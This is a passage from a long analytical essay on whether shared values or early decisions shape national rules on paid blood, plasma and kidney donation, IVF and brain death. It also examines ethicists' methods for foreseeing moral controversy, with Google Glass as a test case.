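In 1921 Percy Oliver, a Red Cross volunteer in London, began keeping a list of unpaid donors whom hospitals could call. The wartime government built a larger service that relied on volunteer donors, and the National Health Service inherited it. Some people wanted to change this system. The economists Michael Cooper and Anthony Culyer, quoted by the historian John Stewart, thought that "payment for blood can be both sensible and humane". Titmuss wrote partly to answer them.

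American hospitals often paid blood donors between the world wars. During the Second World War, the Red Cross collected about 13 million pints from volunteers, so Americans were willing to give blood without pay. But the Red Cross closed the programme in 1945, and the civilian one it started in 1948 operated alongside hospitals and commercial blood banks.

Titmuss's book helped change the American system. In 1973 the federal health department announced a policy of collecting whole blood only from volunteers, citing the hepatitis in commercial blood. From 1978 regulators required labels showing whether blood came from a paid or a volunteer donor, and hospitals stopped using blood from paid donors. Healy notes that decades later many social scientists still believed Americans mostly sold their blood.

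The reform did not change the rules for plasma. Companies already paid people for it, using a process that returns the red cells to the donor, who can then come back as often as twice a week. An industry depended on paid plasma, and nobody had shown that volunteers could replace it, which probably explains the exception better than safety does. Manufacturers can now kill viruses in plasma products but not in whole blood. In 1973, however, they couldn't do so for the clotting products that haemophiliacs use, so Titmuss's argument applied to those at least as strongly as to whole blood.

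### What HIV did to both systems

HIV entered the blood supply before anyone could test for it. The danger was greatest for haemophiliacs, because manufacturers made clotting products by mixing plasma from thousands of people. Suppose a batch contains plasma from 20,000 donors and one donor in 10,000 carries a virus. The chance that at least one carrier contributed to it is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000}\approx 0.86.$$

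If volunteers were ten times less likely to carry the virus, the chance that a batch was contaminated would fall to 18 per cent. But a patient who used ten pooled batches would still have an 86 per cent chance of receiving at least one that was contaminated.

*Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market*, a 1986 article, reports that more than half of Britain's severe haemophiliacs caught HIV, almost certainly from imported products, and describes this as a tragic confirmation of Titmuss's main point. Much of the plasma in those products came from Americans who were paid for it. But volunteers' blood also did great harm. In 2024, Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry estimated that transfusions had given hepatitis C to more than 20,000 people, and it criticised the collection of blood in prisons, which continued until 1984. A batch of clotting product made from Scottish donors' plasma infected more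 than a dozen patients with HIV. In France, which also relied on unpaid donors, the national transfusion centre knowingly distributed contaminated products in 1985, and its director went to prison.

Healy argues that the link between gifts and safety is subtler than Titmuss realised. In January 1983 American blood banks opposed asking donors about their sex lives, while one plasma company had already begun to turn away gay men and other groups at high risk. In Healy's account, blood banks didn't want to insult the volunteers whose goodwill they needed, whereas plasma companies protected their relationships with customers, who were harder to replace than sellers. But commerce also had its failures. One company kept selling its older, riskier clotting product abroad after it had a safer one.

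The disaster changed testing and manufacturing much more than it changed payment. Britain kept its unpaid donors, and American companies kept paying for plasma. By then each system was well established, so its survival doesn't show that it was the only one people's values would have allowed.

Britain also came to depend on plasma from paid donors abroad, though it refused to pay its own. In 1998 the government decided to stop making medicines from British plasma, for fear that it carried the human form of mad cow disease. In 2002 it bought an American company that paid its donors. Patients began to receive medicines made from British plasma again in 2025, but most of the supply still comes from abroad. Americans provide roughly two thirds of the world's plasma for medicines, and more than a third of what the European Union uses. A forecaster who predicted in 1970 that Britain would refuse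 to pay for plasma would have been right about British donors, but would have wrongly expected British patients to receive only unpaid plasma.

### The American ban on selling kidneys

In September 1983 newspapers reported that H. Barry Jacobs, a Virginia doctor, planned to buy kidneys from healthy people, many of them in poor countries, and sell them to American patients. He had lost his medical licence and spent ten months in jail after a fraud conviction involving Medicare, the public health insurer. Officials of the National Kidney Foundation told the New York Times that no law seemed to forbid the plan. Roth suggests in *Kidney sales proposal in 1983* (2014) that Jacobs's record may have helped make the idea repugnant.

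Congress was already considering a national system for sharing organs. *State Organ-Donation Incentives Under the National Organ Transplant Act* (Satel, Morrison and Jones, 2014) describes how a ban on sales became part of the plan. Jacobs testified before Al Gore's subcommittee in November 1983 and talked frankly about how much money he could make. Other witnesses repeated Titmuss's warning that payment would drive out giving. In 1984 Congress made it a crime to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", with a fine of up to $50,000 as well as the prison term.

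Legislators could have permitted rewards that didn't come from patients. Gore himself spoke favourably of vouchers, or a tax credit for a dead donor's estate, if voluntary donation proved inadequate. Satel and colleagues argue that the ban was aimed only at buying and selling, though they support rewards for donors and so have reason to read it narrowly. Others have read it more broadly. Pennsylvania passed a law to help pay for donors' funerals by sending money straight to the funeral home, but the scheme failed because of worries about the federal ban.

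The United States would probably have banned kidney sales even without Jacobs. Britain banned them in 1989, after newspapers revealed that Turkish men had sold kidneys in London. That May, the World Health Organization called for a global ban on commercial trafficking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Body Parts Needed for Transplants*. Almost every country now forbids such sales. Jacobs may have had more effect on the wording of the American ban. If Congress had first taken up the issue because of a proposal for tax credits, it might have banned brokers and let the government reward donors.

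### How Iran came to pay

Iranian surgeons performed only about 100 kidney transplants between 1967 and 1985. From 1980 the government paid for patients to have transplants abroad, and more than 400 went, mostly to Britain, where they received kidneys from living relatives. *Iranian Model of Paid and Regulated Living-Unrelated Kidney Donation* (Ghods and Savaj, 2006) describes how the cost and the waiting list grew, leading the health authorities to set up two transplant teams at home in 1985. By 1988 many patients still had no relative who could donate. Sending them abroad was unaffordable, and Iran had no working programme for taking organs from the dead, so the government chose to pay living strangers for their kidneys.

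In Iran, a charity run by kidney patients introduces donors to recipients, and the state pays for the operation. The government gives the donor money and health insurance, and the patient usually adds a sum that the charity arranges beforehand. By the end of 2005, living strangers had supplied 15,365 of the country's 19,609 transplanted kidneys. The practice came before the law on the government's incentive, which *Compensated Kidney Donation in Iran* (Heidary Rouchi et al, 2009) dates to 1997.

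Ghods and Savaj, who worked in Iran's paid kidney donation programme, say that it eliminated the waiting list by 1999. They acknowledge that this was easier because many villagers with kidney failure were never diagnosed. In their study of 500 transplants, 84 per cent of the paid donors were poor, but so were half the recipients. Critics reply that brokers operate anyway and that debt motivates donors more than generosity does.

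Iranian religious values permitted paid kidney donation but didn't require it. Vyltsan (2025), in *Transplantation, Religion and Law*, quotes an April 1979 ruling by Ayatollah Khomeini that allowed people to give a kidney to save a life. His successor, Ali Khamenei, ruled that donors could accept money. The Halachic Organ Donor Society's *Renal Transplantation in Iran* says that strong cultural and religious objections prevented donation from the dead. But Khomeini's ruling had also allowed doctors to take a dead person's kidney if the family agreed, so the clergy weren't united against it. Ghahramani, Rizvi and Padilla (2012), in *Paid Donation a Global View*, point instead to the lack of a law on deceased donors. Pakistan, another Muslim country with a large trade in kidneys, banned the trade in 2007.

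Iran passed a law on brain death in 2000, and each transplant centre must now get at least a fifth of its organs from brain-dead donors. *20 Years Iranian Experience of Organ Donation* (Haghighi, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift away from using paid strangers as donors. This suggests that payment was partly a response to having no alternative, because a new source of organs would have made less difference if Iranians had come to prefer paying. Still, in 2025 the state paid donors up to 1.1 billion rials, roughly $1,000 at the market exchange rate.

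### How organisations keep a gift a gift

Healy argues more broadly that people's generosity depends on organisations that ask for it. In his account, the agencies that collect blood and organs "evoke and sustain altruism" by giving people chances to donate and telling the public what a donation means. A family in an intensive care unit may never have thought about organ donation until a coordinator raises it and describes it as a way for something good to come of the death.

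According to Healy, American transplant advocates overcame public unease partly by calling donation the "gift of life". In a passage quoted in Reason's *How "the Gift of Life" Comes Up Short*, he says the success of this idea has made a market harder to defend. A survey taken now would therefore record values that decades of campaigning helped to form. Using it to explain the 1984 ban on organ sales might mistake an effect of the ban and the campaigns for their cause.

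### Would Americans accept payment?

American opinion is more favourable to payment than American law. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, surveyed 2,666 adults chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, race and education. Each person considered one of eight systems for paying donors, which differed in the form of payment (cash or something like a tax credit), its value ($30,000 or $100,000) and who paid (a public agency or the patient). Participants chose between that system and the current one five times, as the assumed number of transplants rose from 19,000 a year, about the actual figure, to 38,000, enough to meet all demand.

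| Who pays the donor | Support with no extra transplants | Support if supply meets demand |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | 64% | 77% |
| Patient | 49% | 63% |

About 46 per cent supported payment at every level and 21 per cent opposed it at every level. Another 18 per cent switched from opposition to support once the gain was large enough, and 4.5 per cent switched the other way. The form and size of the payment made little difference to support. Participants objected most to payment by patients, which they thought unfair to patients who couldn't afford it. Having a public agency pay instead of the patient raised support by about as much as a 57-percentage-point increase in the share of demand met.

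The choices were hypothetical, but Elias and colleagues also offered participants a dollar if they let the researchers donate another dollar to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Only 21 per cent of the firm opponents accepted, compared with 43 per cent of everyone else. Many opponents therefore gave up money for their view.

These results don't show what Americans would have said in 1983, because everyone in the survey first read about the shortage. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, information on how payment could relieve the shortage raised support from 52 to 72 per cent. The survey results do suggest that Jacobs proposed the least popular version of the idea, in which patients would buy kidneys through a broker. Even in 1983, opinion on payment by a public agency might have been quite different.

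Recent American bills mostly avoid payment by patients. A 2022 bill would have authorised government-run pilot studies of rewards, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed as a way to gather evidence. The End Kidney Deaths Act, introduced in Congress in 2024 and again in 2025, would give a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to people who donate a kidney to a stranger.

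A 2010 European directive requires organ donation to be voluntary and unpaid, and a 2024 regulation, which applies from August 2027, sets the same rule for blood, plasma, tissues and cells. But the regulation lets countries compensate living donors for their losses, including with fixed allowances. Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic already give plasma donors a fixed sum. These donors receive money, as American donors do, but under European law it counts as compensation.

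### Values or early decisions?

The American treatment of blood is the best evidence that similar values can lead to different rules. Americans donate whole blood but sell plasma, and the whole-blood system went from largely commercial to voluntary within about a decade. It's hard to believe that Americans' values changed that fast, or that people cared deeply about commerce in red cells but not in plasma. Existing suppliers, and officials' choice of which part to reform, explain the result better.

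Values seem to have mattered more for kidneys. Countries with very different histories have banned open sales, and Iran's exception arose when it had few other ways to treat its patients. But whether the state may reward a donor is less settled, and probably depends more on how the first law was drafted and which organisations grew up around it than on values.

To tell whether values shape the rules or the rules shape values, a researcher would need opinions from before the rules existed. Few such surveys survive, and later ones can't replace them if people learn to approve of whatever their country does. The next best evidence would come from places with similar people and different rules. Several Canadian provinces ban payment for plasma and others allow it, and in a 2018 paper Lacetera and Macis found that roughly seven in ten Canadians favoured paying. Researchers could survey two neighbouring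 provinces before one changed its rule, then again five and ten years later. If opinion moved only where the rule had changed, the rule would be shaping values. If opinion stayed the same in both provinces and the new rule didn't last, values would be the better explanation.

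## Do countries that judge separately reach the same verdict?

Rules on paying for plasma and kidneys differ even between countries with similar values, but countries with very different religions, governments and histories have reached the same verdict on some other medical options. If each country judged for itself, chance events in any one country can't explain the agreement. The cause was probably something the countries shared, which a forecaster might have been able to identify in advance.

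Huemer uses this kind of argument about the abolition of slavery, but countries didn't all abolish it separately. Britain used treaties and its navy to make other countries give up the slave trade. The same doubt applies to IVF and to brain death, the idea that a person whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead even if a machine keeps the heart beating. Much of the world now accepts both, but countries had many chances to influence one another.

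### The spread of IVF

*How many infants have been born with the help of assisted reproductive technology?* (Adamson, Creighton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that IVF and related techniques produced between 9.8 and 13.0 million babies from 1978 to 2018. The range is wide because many clinics don't report their results, so the researchers had to estimate those clinics' totals. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) cites preliminary data that add 3 to 4 million births after 2018, for a total of 13 to 17 million by 2024.

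ScienceAlert reports that the births up to 2018 took place in 101 countries, about half of the world's total. Most of the others probably lack clinics because they are poor or small. Adamson told Lyne that without public funding, IVF is largely out of reach in many parts of the world. A country without a clinic may never have judged the procedure, so it shouldn't count as rejecting it.

Legal acceptance has taken different forms. *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction*, a review of national laws, lists 43 European countries, 38 of which have legislation specifically on assisted reproduction. Ireland was one of the five without it. *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* (McDermott, Ronan and Butler, 2022) describes how doctors there had practised IVF since 1987 without such a law. The Irish parliament passed one in 2024.

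Costa Rica is the best-known holdout. A 1995 presidential decree allowed IVF for married couples, and 15 babies were born as a result. In 2000 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court struck the decree down, because IVF destroys embryos and the court held that human life has legal protection from conception. Infertile couples took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2012 that the ban violated their rights to private life and to found a family. It interpreted "conception" as the moment an embryo implants in the womb. Costa Rica's legislature still didn't pass a law allowing IVF, so the president issued a new decree in 2015. The constitutional chamber blocked that decree too, until the Inter-American Court ordered in 2016 that it take effect.

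Italy never banned IVF, but its 2004 law forbade donated eggs and sperm. It also limited doctors to creating three embryos at a time, required them to transfer all of them at once, and allowed freezing only in exceptional cases. The Constitutional Court struck down the limit of three in 2009. Spain, another mainly Catholic country, had passed one of Europe's most permissive laws in 1988, allowing donated eggs and treatment for single women.

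### Disagreement about who may use it

Countries that accept IVF still disagree about who may have it and whose eggs and sperm they may use. Poland and the Czech Republic limit treatment to heterosexual couples, while Britain also treats single women and lesbian couples. Sweden and Britain have abolished donor anonymity, but Estonia and Canada still allow it, according to *The Pandora's box of transparency opened by direct-to-consumer genetic testing*.

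IVF is common in Japan. Takahashi, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Perspectives on Assisted Reproductive Technology Using Third‐Party Gametes in Japan*, report that assisted reproduction accounted for 85,048 babies in 2023, more than one in nine births. But only 22 of the 416 clinics that answered their survey had ever provided treatment with donated eggs or sperm. Takahashi and colleagues also cite an international report in which about two thirds of responding countries described such donation as common. Japan has no comprehensive law on the subject, and a bill submitted in February 2025 did not pass. Some Japanese patients go to the United States or to Taiwan, which permits donation only for married couples.

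A prediction in 1978 that countries would accept IVF for married couples using their own eggs and sperm would have been right almost everywhere. The other rules on IVF differ between countries, so predicting them would have required a separate forecast for each one. Some of these differences may be temporary, since the same international report describes a trend towards telling donor-conceived children more about their origins.

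### Brain death since 1968

The definition of brain death was meant to solve a problem created by ventilators. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients on ventilators whose hearts kept beating although their brains seemed to have stopped working. They called this condition *coma dépassé*, or "a state beyond coma". In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed treating such patients as dead. The patient had to show no response, even to pain, no spontaneous movement or breathing, and no reflexes. Doctors were to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and, if possible, confirm the result by checking for electrical activity in the brain. The committee's stated reasons for changing the definition of death were the burden of keeping these patients on ventilators and the controversy over taking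 organs for transplantation.

Lewis, Bakkar and colleagues (2020) made the largest count of countries that have adopted brain death, in *Determination of death by neurologic criteria around the world*. They reached contacts in 136 countries between January 2018 and April 2019 and found that 83 had an official national protocol for determining it. Those 83 are 61 per cent of the countries they reached, but only 42 per cent of all countries. If every country they couldn't reach also had a protocol, the share would be about 73 per cent. The true share is probably much closer to 42, because countries where researchers can't find a contact are likely to have few specialists and intensive care units. Later reviews, including *Death pluralism*, still rely on this count.

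An earlier survey of 80 countries found professional standards for brain death in 88 per cent and legal standards in 69 per cent, according to the Halachic Organ Donor Society's *Brain Death World Wide*. Lewis and colleagues' figure in 2020 was lower, but they reached many more countries, so the difference doesn't mean that countries changed their minds. Acceptance is closest to complete in Europe, where 93 per cent of the 28 countries that answered the survey in *Brain death determination in Europe* (Crippa, Bronco and colleagues, 2014) had a specific law on brain death.

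Even countries that accept brain death disagree about which parts of the brain must have stopped working, so the same patient could count as dead in one country and alive in another. Most protocols require the whole brain to have stopped, but Britain and India require only that the brainstem has, because it controls breathing and consciousness. Of the 78 distinct protocols that Lewis and colleagues compared, 71 mentioned a test of whether the patient can breathe without the ventilator, and 22 always required an additional test such as a scan. Sweden requires one physician to take part, while South Korea may require as many as six, according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*.

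This can happen within the United States too. All fifty states recognise brain death, most through versions of a 1981 model law, but they apply it differently, as *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (2025) explains. New Jersey doesn't let doctors declare brain death when doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until 2018. Each state issued a death certificate for her.

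The model law requires that "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly stopped. But some patients who pass the standard tests still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps regulate hormones. Critics say doctors are therefore declaring people dead who don't meet the legal definition. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising the law in 2021. Some members of its drafting committee wanted to change the law to match the tests, while others wanted stricter tests or a right for families to refuse them. They didn't agree, and the Commission paused the work in 2023. That year American medical societies issued a new guideline that lets doctors declare brain death even if the hypothalamus still works.

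Doctors and legislators produced most of this agreement, and they may be more convinced than the public. Even some doctors have doubts. In an international survey described by the physician Torrey Boland, 57 per cent disagreed that brain death equates to cardiac death, though some may have meant only that the two are medically different. So many countries have a verdict on brain death in law and medical practice, but no clear one in public opinion.

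### What ten matching verdicts are worth

Suppose ten countries all accept a new option. On one hypothesis, shared values gave each country a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. On the other, chance decided, and each had a 50 per cent chance. If the countries judged independently, the shared-values hypothesis makes ten acceptances more likely by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10}\approx 357.$$

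Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour shared values by 357 to 1. But if the other nine countries copied the first, only one country made a judgment, and the odds are 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

Real countries sometimes copy and sometimes judge for themselves. If each of the nine had a probability $c$ of copying the first and otherwise judged independently, the factor would be

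$$\frac{0.9}{0.5}\left(\frac{c+0.9(1-c)}{c+0.5(1-c)}\right)^{9}.$$

When $c$ is one half, this comes to about 15. So even if half the countries judge independently, the evidence is more than 20 times weaker than it looks.

Societies can resemble each other because one borrowed from the other or because both descend from the same culture, as *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* explains. Social scientists call this *Galton's problem*, after the statistician Francis Galton. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited studies comparing countries' economic development or values and found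 that few controlled for this problem. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations, and half could no longer be distinguished from zero after they accounted for connections between countries. For the same reason, the similar trends in moral opinion across 94 societies may be weaker evidence that societies reach the same verdict separately.

Doctors who offered IVF in different countries often knew one another. Robert Edwards, for example, had worked in Baltimore in 1965 with Howard Jones, whose clinic with Georgeanna Jones was the first in America to produce an IVF baby. The Harvard report on brain death gave other countries a ready-made proposal from a famous university. Of the 83 brain-death protocols Lewis and colleagues collected, 78 differ, but this doesn't make the verdicts independent, because a country can copy the basic idea and write its own tests.

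Patients who travel abroad for treatment also connect countries' verdicts, but their effect on a ban at home can go either way. A ban may come to seem pointless if people who can afford a plane ticket can avoid it. But travel can also help a ban survive, because the couples with the most money and influence no longer need to fight it. In 2010, Turkey tried to prevent such travel by forbidding its citizens to go abroad for donated eggs or sperm.

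But a government that studies another country's law and adopts it because its own citizens would approve is still making a judgment. Costa Rica's judges and Italy's parliament knew that other countries allowed more, and still chose to allow less. The calculation is therefore too harsh if many countries copied only what suited them.

It may also be too generous, because chance and shared values aren't the only possible explanations. Infertile couples everywhere want children, and doctors everywhere gain from offering a new treatment. If such pressures alone gave each country an 80 per cent chance of accepting IVF, ten independent acceptances would favour shared values by only about 3 to 1. Countries also learned the same facts. If most early IVF babies had been gravely ill, ten countries might have independently banned the procedure.

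### Countries that decided early or apart

The best evidence would come from countries that reached a verdict before they could learn what others had decided. For IVF, India came closest to an independent start. In October 1978, about ten weeks after Louise Brown's birth, the physician Subhash Mukherjee announced that a baby had been born in Calcutta through IVF, using different methods. But a committee appointed by the state government dismissed his claim, and he killed himself in 1981. Indian scientists accepted his work only decades later. His case is evidence that people could invent IVF independently, but the officials mainly judged whether he was telling the truth, not whether the procedure was morally right.

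Religious authorities provide better evidence, because they reasoned from their own traditions. In 1980, several years before Egypt had an IVF clinic, the Egyptian jurist Gad al-Haq ruled that Muslims could use IVF if the egg and sperm came from a married couple. He had heard about the British birth, but he had no reason to defer to British opinion. The Vatican reached the opposite verdict in 1987, condemning IVF even when a married couple used their own egg and sperm. Most countries with a Catholic majority allowed IVF anyway, so the desire for children seems to have counted for more there than the Church's teaching.

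China and the Soviet Union, whose governments drew on neither religion, also accepted IVF in the 1980s. If we count Britain, Egypt, China and the Soviet Union as four independent acceptances, they favour shared values by about 10 to 1 on the original figures of 90 and 50 per cent. Costa Rica's ban cuts those odds to about 2 to 1, because a rejection has a probability of 10 per cent under shared values and 50 per cent under the other hypothesis. That may give the ban too much weight, because it came from five of seven judges and overturned what the government had allowed. Costa Rica's later acceptance adds almost no evidence, since an international court imposed it.

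Independent verdicts on brain death are harder to find. French medical authorities, the World Medical Association and the Harvard committee all took up the question in the late 1960s, but they faced the same new technology and read the same news about heart transplants. Denmark came closest to judging for itself. After a long public debate, its Council of Ethics advised in 1988 that a person is dead only when the heart has stopped, but Parliament adopted brain death in 1990. By then Denmark was the last country in western Europe without it, and Danish surgeons wanted to transplant hearts as their neighbours did. Japan did not adopt brain death until 1997, which suggests that countries could resist this pressure for a long time.

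### Cases chosen because they agree

People often cite IVF and brain death as examples of convergence because countries converged on them. This selection matters more if countries copy each other. Suppose that chance alone decides the verdict on each of 20 options, with acceptance and rejection equally likely. If ten countries judge independently, the probability that all ten accept a given option is 1 in 1,024, so a search of all 20 would probably find no unanimous acceptance. If nine countries always copy the first, all ten will accept about half of the options. Someone could then cite two of these as evidence that values determine verdicts, even though chance decided them.

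Commercial surrogacy, in which a woman is paid to carry a child for someone else, suggests less agreement between countries than IVF does. It involves the same clinics, doctors and travelling patients, and the same wish for a child. Yet *Surrogacy and "Procreative Tourism"* lists France, Germany, Italy and Spain as banning all surrogacy, while California enforces paid contracts. A fairer test would follow every reproductive technique that became available after 1978, record each country's verdict at fixed intervals, and count countries that copied one another as a single case.

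## Have ethicists' methods for foreseeing moral controversy worked?

Comparing countries' verdicts afterwards can't help anyone who has to decide about a technology while it is new. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such decisions are hard. People can easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies, customers and laws depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. American officials faced this *Collingridge dilemma* with paid plasma, because an industry had grown up around it before anyone knew that pooled plasma could spread HIV.

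Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, describe a moral version of the dilemma. A technology can change the values people use to judge it, so its early critics don't know which standards people will later apply. Several philosophers, many of them in the Netherlands, have still developed methods for foreseeing moral controversy.

### Arguments that keep coming back

In 2007 two Dutch scholars, Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, catalogued the arguments people make about new technologies. An ethicist using the catalogue starts with the promises a technology's supporters make, then works out which stock objections each promise will provoke and how supporters usually reply.

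Most debates begin with consequences. Critics can say that a promised benefit won't happen, that it will cost too much, or that it isn't a benefit. Supporters of cochlear implants, for example, said the devices would let deaf people hear, but some deaf people answered that they had their own language and culture. If arguments about consequences don't settle the matter, critics appeal to rights, fairness or the good life. Supporters can answer an appeal to rights by citing a more important right, denying that the right applies, or interpreting it in their own favour. They often dismiss warnings about playing God as private beliefs.

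Other stock arguments concern technological change itself. Supporters first call an invention revolutionary to attract money. When critics respond that nobody knows what a revolutionary invention will do, supporters start to say that it is nothing new. Supporters of nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules, pointed out, for example, that soot already contains particles that small. Supporters also predict that people will get used to the invention, as they did with IVF, while critics predict that it will lead by small steps to something worse.

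The catalogue lists arguments for both sides but doesn't predict which will win. Even the argument that people will get used to a technology is an unreliable forecast. The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 banned the creation of embryos for research but called for a review after five years to see whether moral views had changed. Twenty years later, parliament had not lifted the ban, although an official evaluation had recommended doing so.

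### Scenarios in which morality changes too

In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding used the catalogue to write *techno-moral scenarios*, stories about the future in which technology and morality change each other. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, argues that ordinary scenarios rely on technologists for their moral content, leave out disputes, and treat moral beliefs as if technology couldn't affect them.

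In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), the philosopher Philip Brey describes three steps for writing a scenario. Writers first describe the technology and the existing beliefs, practices and rules it may affect. They then use the catalogue to work out what people will argue about, and finally judge which resolution is most plausible. The resolution can alter both the technology and people's morals, and the next stage of the scenario starts from there. Boenink and her colleagues set their example in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, where advances in molecular medicine change how people think about medical experiments on humans. Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink wrote a similar scenario about testing people for genetic susceptibility to common diseases in *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*.

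Unlike the catalogue, a scenario predicts a specific outcome, but the chance of error grows with each stage, so even the most plausible scenario can be more likely wrong than right. If a scenario's writers have a 60 per cent chance of picking the right resolution at each of three stages, they have only a 22 per cent chance of getting all three right (0.6³).

### Brey's anticipatory technology ethics

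Brey objects that techno-moral scenarios cover the issues people will argue about rather than the ones they should. The public may overlook an important issue because the device that raises it is complicated, or get upset because of a false belief. But covering the arguments people will actually have is an advantage for predicting a verdict, because a society can settle on a judgment for bad reasons, and a forecaster needs to foresee those too.

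Brey's own method, *anticipatory technology ethics*, starts by forecasting what a technology will become. Ethicists ask engineers about the technology in general, and consult forecasting studies and panels of experts about likely devices and uses. They then look for problems at three levels: the technology itself, the devices built with it, and particular applications. With nuclear technology, radioactive waste is a problem at the first level, whatever anyone builds. A bomb raises problems at the second, and building a power plant without listening to the people who live nearby is a problem at the third.

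At each level, ethicists compare the forecast with a checklist of about thirty concerns, ranging from bodily harm to justice between generations. To apply an item such as privacy, they define the conditions that would satisfy it. They then assess how serious each problem is, how it conflicts with other values, and how likely it is to become a significant public issue. Brey gives no procedure for estimating that likelihood, the part of the assessment most useful for predicting a society's verdict.

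He acknowledges that checklists are incomplete. Most would miss the proposal that advanced robots should have rights, for example, so he recommends also reading the ethical literature and consulting people's moral intuitions. A checklist of values widely accepted today is especially likely to miss a future dispute about who or what deserves moral consideration.

### Google Glass under two methods

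In 2012 Google unveiled Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small screen, and the next year it began selling them to selected users for $1,500. Both methods already existed, so one can ask which controversies they would have helped predict.

A scenario writer would have started from the fact that people accepted phone cameras but could usually see when someone was pointing one at them. Supporters promised hands-free photographs and information. The obvious objection was that wearers could record strangers without their consent. The writer could have drawn three replies from the catalogue: phones already do this, people will adapt, and the fault lies with users rather than devices. Critics could have answered that constant recording and face recognition would come next.

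People did make these arguments. *Glass Half Empty*, an essay on the UCLA Law Review's website, points out that writing, cameras and email would all once have looked like worrying shifts from forgetting to remembering. Boesel (2014), in *Google Glass Doesn't Erode Privacy. Human Behavior Does*, blamed people. But such matches are easy to find afterwards, because the catalogue has a place for almost every argument and its opposite.

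Brey's method would have identified the problem more precisely. At the level of the technology, any wearable camera can record people who haven't agreed to it. At the level of the device, Glass had its camera at eye height, and others couldn't easily tell whether it was on. At the level of applications, wearers might use it in bars or changing rooms, or combine it with face recognition. Brey defines privacy of information as the right to control who can access information about oneself, and people near a wearer would have lost much of that control. The analysis also suggests remedies, such as a conspicuous recording light.

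Neither method would have predicted how strongly people would react to Google Glass. Some wearers reported being attacked in public. *Through Google-Colored Glass(es)* cites an April 2014 poll by the firm Toluna in which 72 per cent of the public supposedly hated Glass, but press reports described that 72 per cent as people who were reluctant to wear it because of privacy concerns. Google stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015.

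Millions of people have since bought the camera glasses that Meta makes with Ray-Ban, so many have evidently accepted them in practice, although opinion and law are less settled. Both methods would have identified privacy as a concern with both products, so they can't explain why one failed and the other sold. Price, appearance and ten more years of phone cameras may all have contributed, but an ethicist in 2012 could not have known how much each would matter.

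### Watching a value change

Kudina and Verbeek consider techno-moral scenarios too speculative to be reliable. They also reject treating a new technology as a social experiment and regulating it as problems appear, because this gives up on anticipating moral change. Instead, they looked at online discussions of Google Glass to see how people were giving privacy new meanings. In their view, technologies help shape what a value means to people. For instance, someone who thought of privacy as keeping strangers out of her home might see a stranger wearing a camera and start to wonder whether she could still go unrecorded in a café.

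Kudina and Verbeek claim only a "modest" form of anticipation. Their approach can detect a new concern before pollsters think to ask about it, but people who comment online aren't a random sample. Language models could now read far more of these comments, but a larger sample would have the same bias. A change in what privacy means also doesn't reveal whether people will accept the device. People who grow more worried about being recorded, for example, may demand either a ban or a better warning light.

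### Which changes in values are possible?

While Kudina and Verbeek study one value and one device, Danaher wants to map all the systems of values that future societies might adopt. He describes such a system by what people treat as good, whose interests they count (the moral circle), how they rank these things, and whether they try, for example, to maximise or protect them. People can add or drop a good, widen or narrow the moral circle, or change the ranking. Both new ideas and new material conditions can cause these changes.

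To draw a map, researchers choose a few dimensions, such as how much a society values freedom and equality, and work out which combinations are possible. They then use history, comparisons between cultures and experiments to learn what moves societies from one combination to another. Danaher's own example is a triangle whose corners are imaginary societies that rely on individual, collective or artificial intelligence, each with values that support that kind of intelligence.

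Danaher lists ten familiar goods, including pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health. There are 3,628,800 (10!) ways to rank them, even before anyone decides whose interests count. Because there are so many possible value systems, he would leave out implausible ones, such as a system in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees.

Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, proposes a criterion for which possibilities to leave out. A *realistic possibility* must be consistent with what we know and also have positive support, such as a plausible mechanism for it or a historical precedent. Nobody can point to either for a society devoted to scratching knees. Hopster also considers Danaher's list of goods too fixed. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West, and few people in England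 now care whether someone's parents were married.

In 1977, both acceptance and prohibition of IVF would have passed Hopster's test. Couples' wish for children was a mechanism for acceptance, and donor insemination was a precedent. Fear of birth defects was a mechanism for prohibition, and governments had banned other medical practices before. The test rules out strange futures, but people in 1977 could not have used it to predict whether IVF would be accepted or banned, which was what they most wanted to know.

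Hopster thinks attempts to predict which value changes are most likely may be futile. He advises engineers to start with changes that would make a design harmful, check whether they are realistic, and make the design adaptable. He compares this to climate planning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change once judged it highly unlikely that a major Atlantic current would collapse this century, but a collapse would do so much damage that planners should still consider it. Forecasts based on argument advantage are bolder because they predict a direction and can be wrong.

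### Nordmann's criticism

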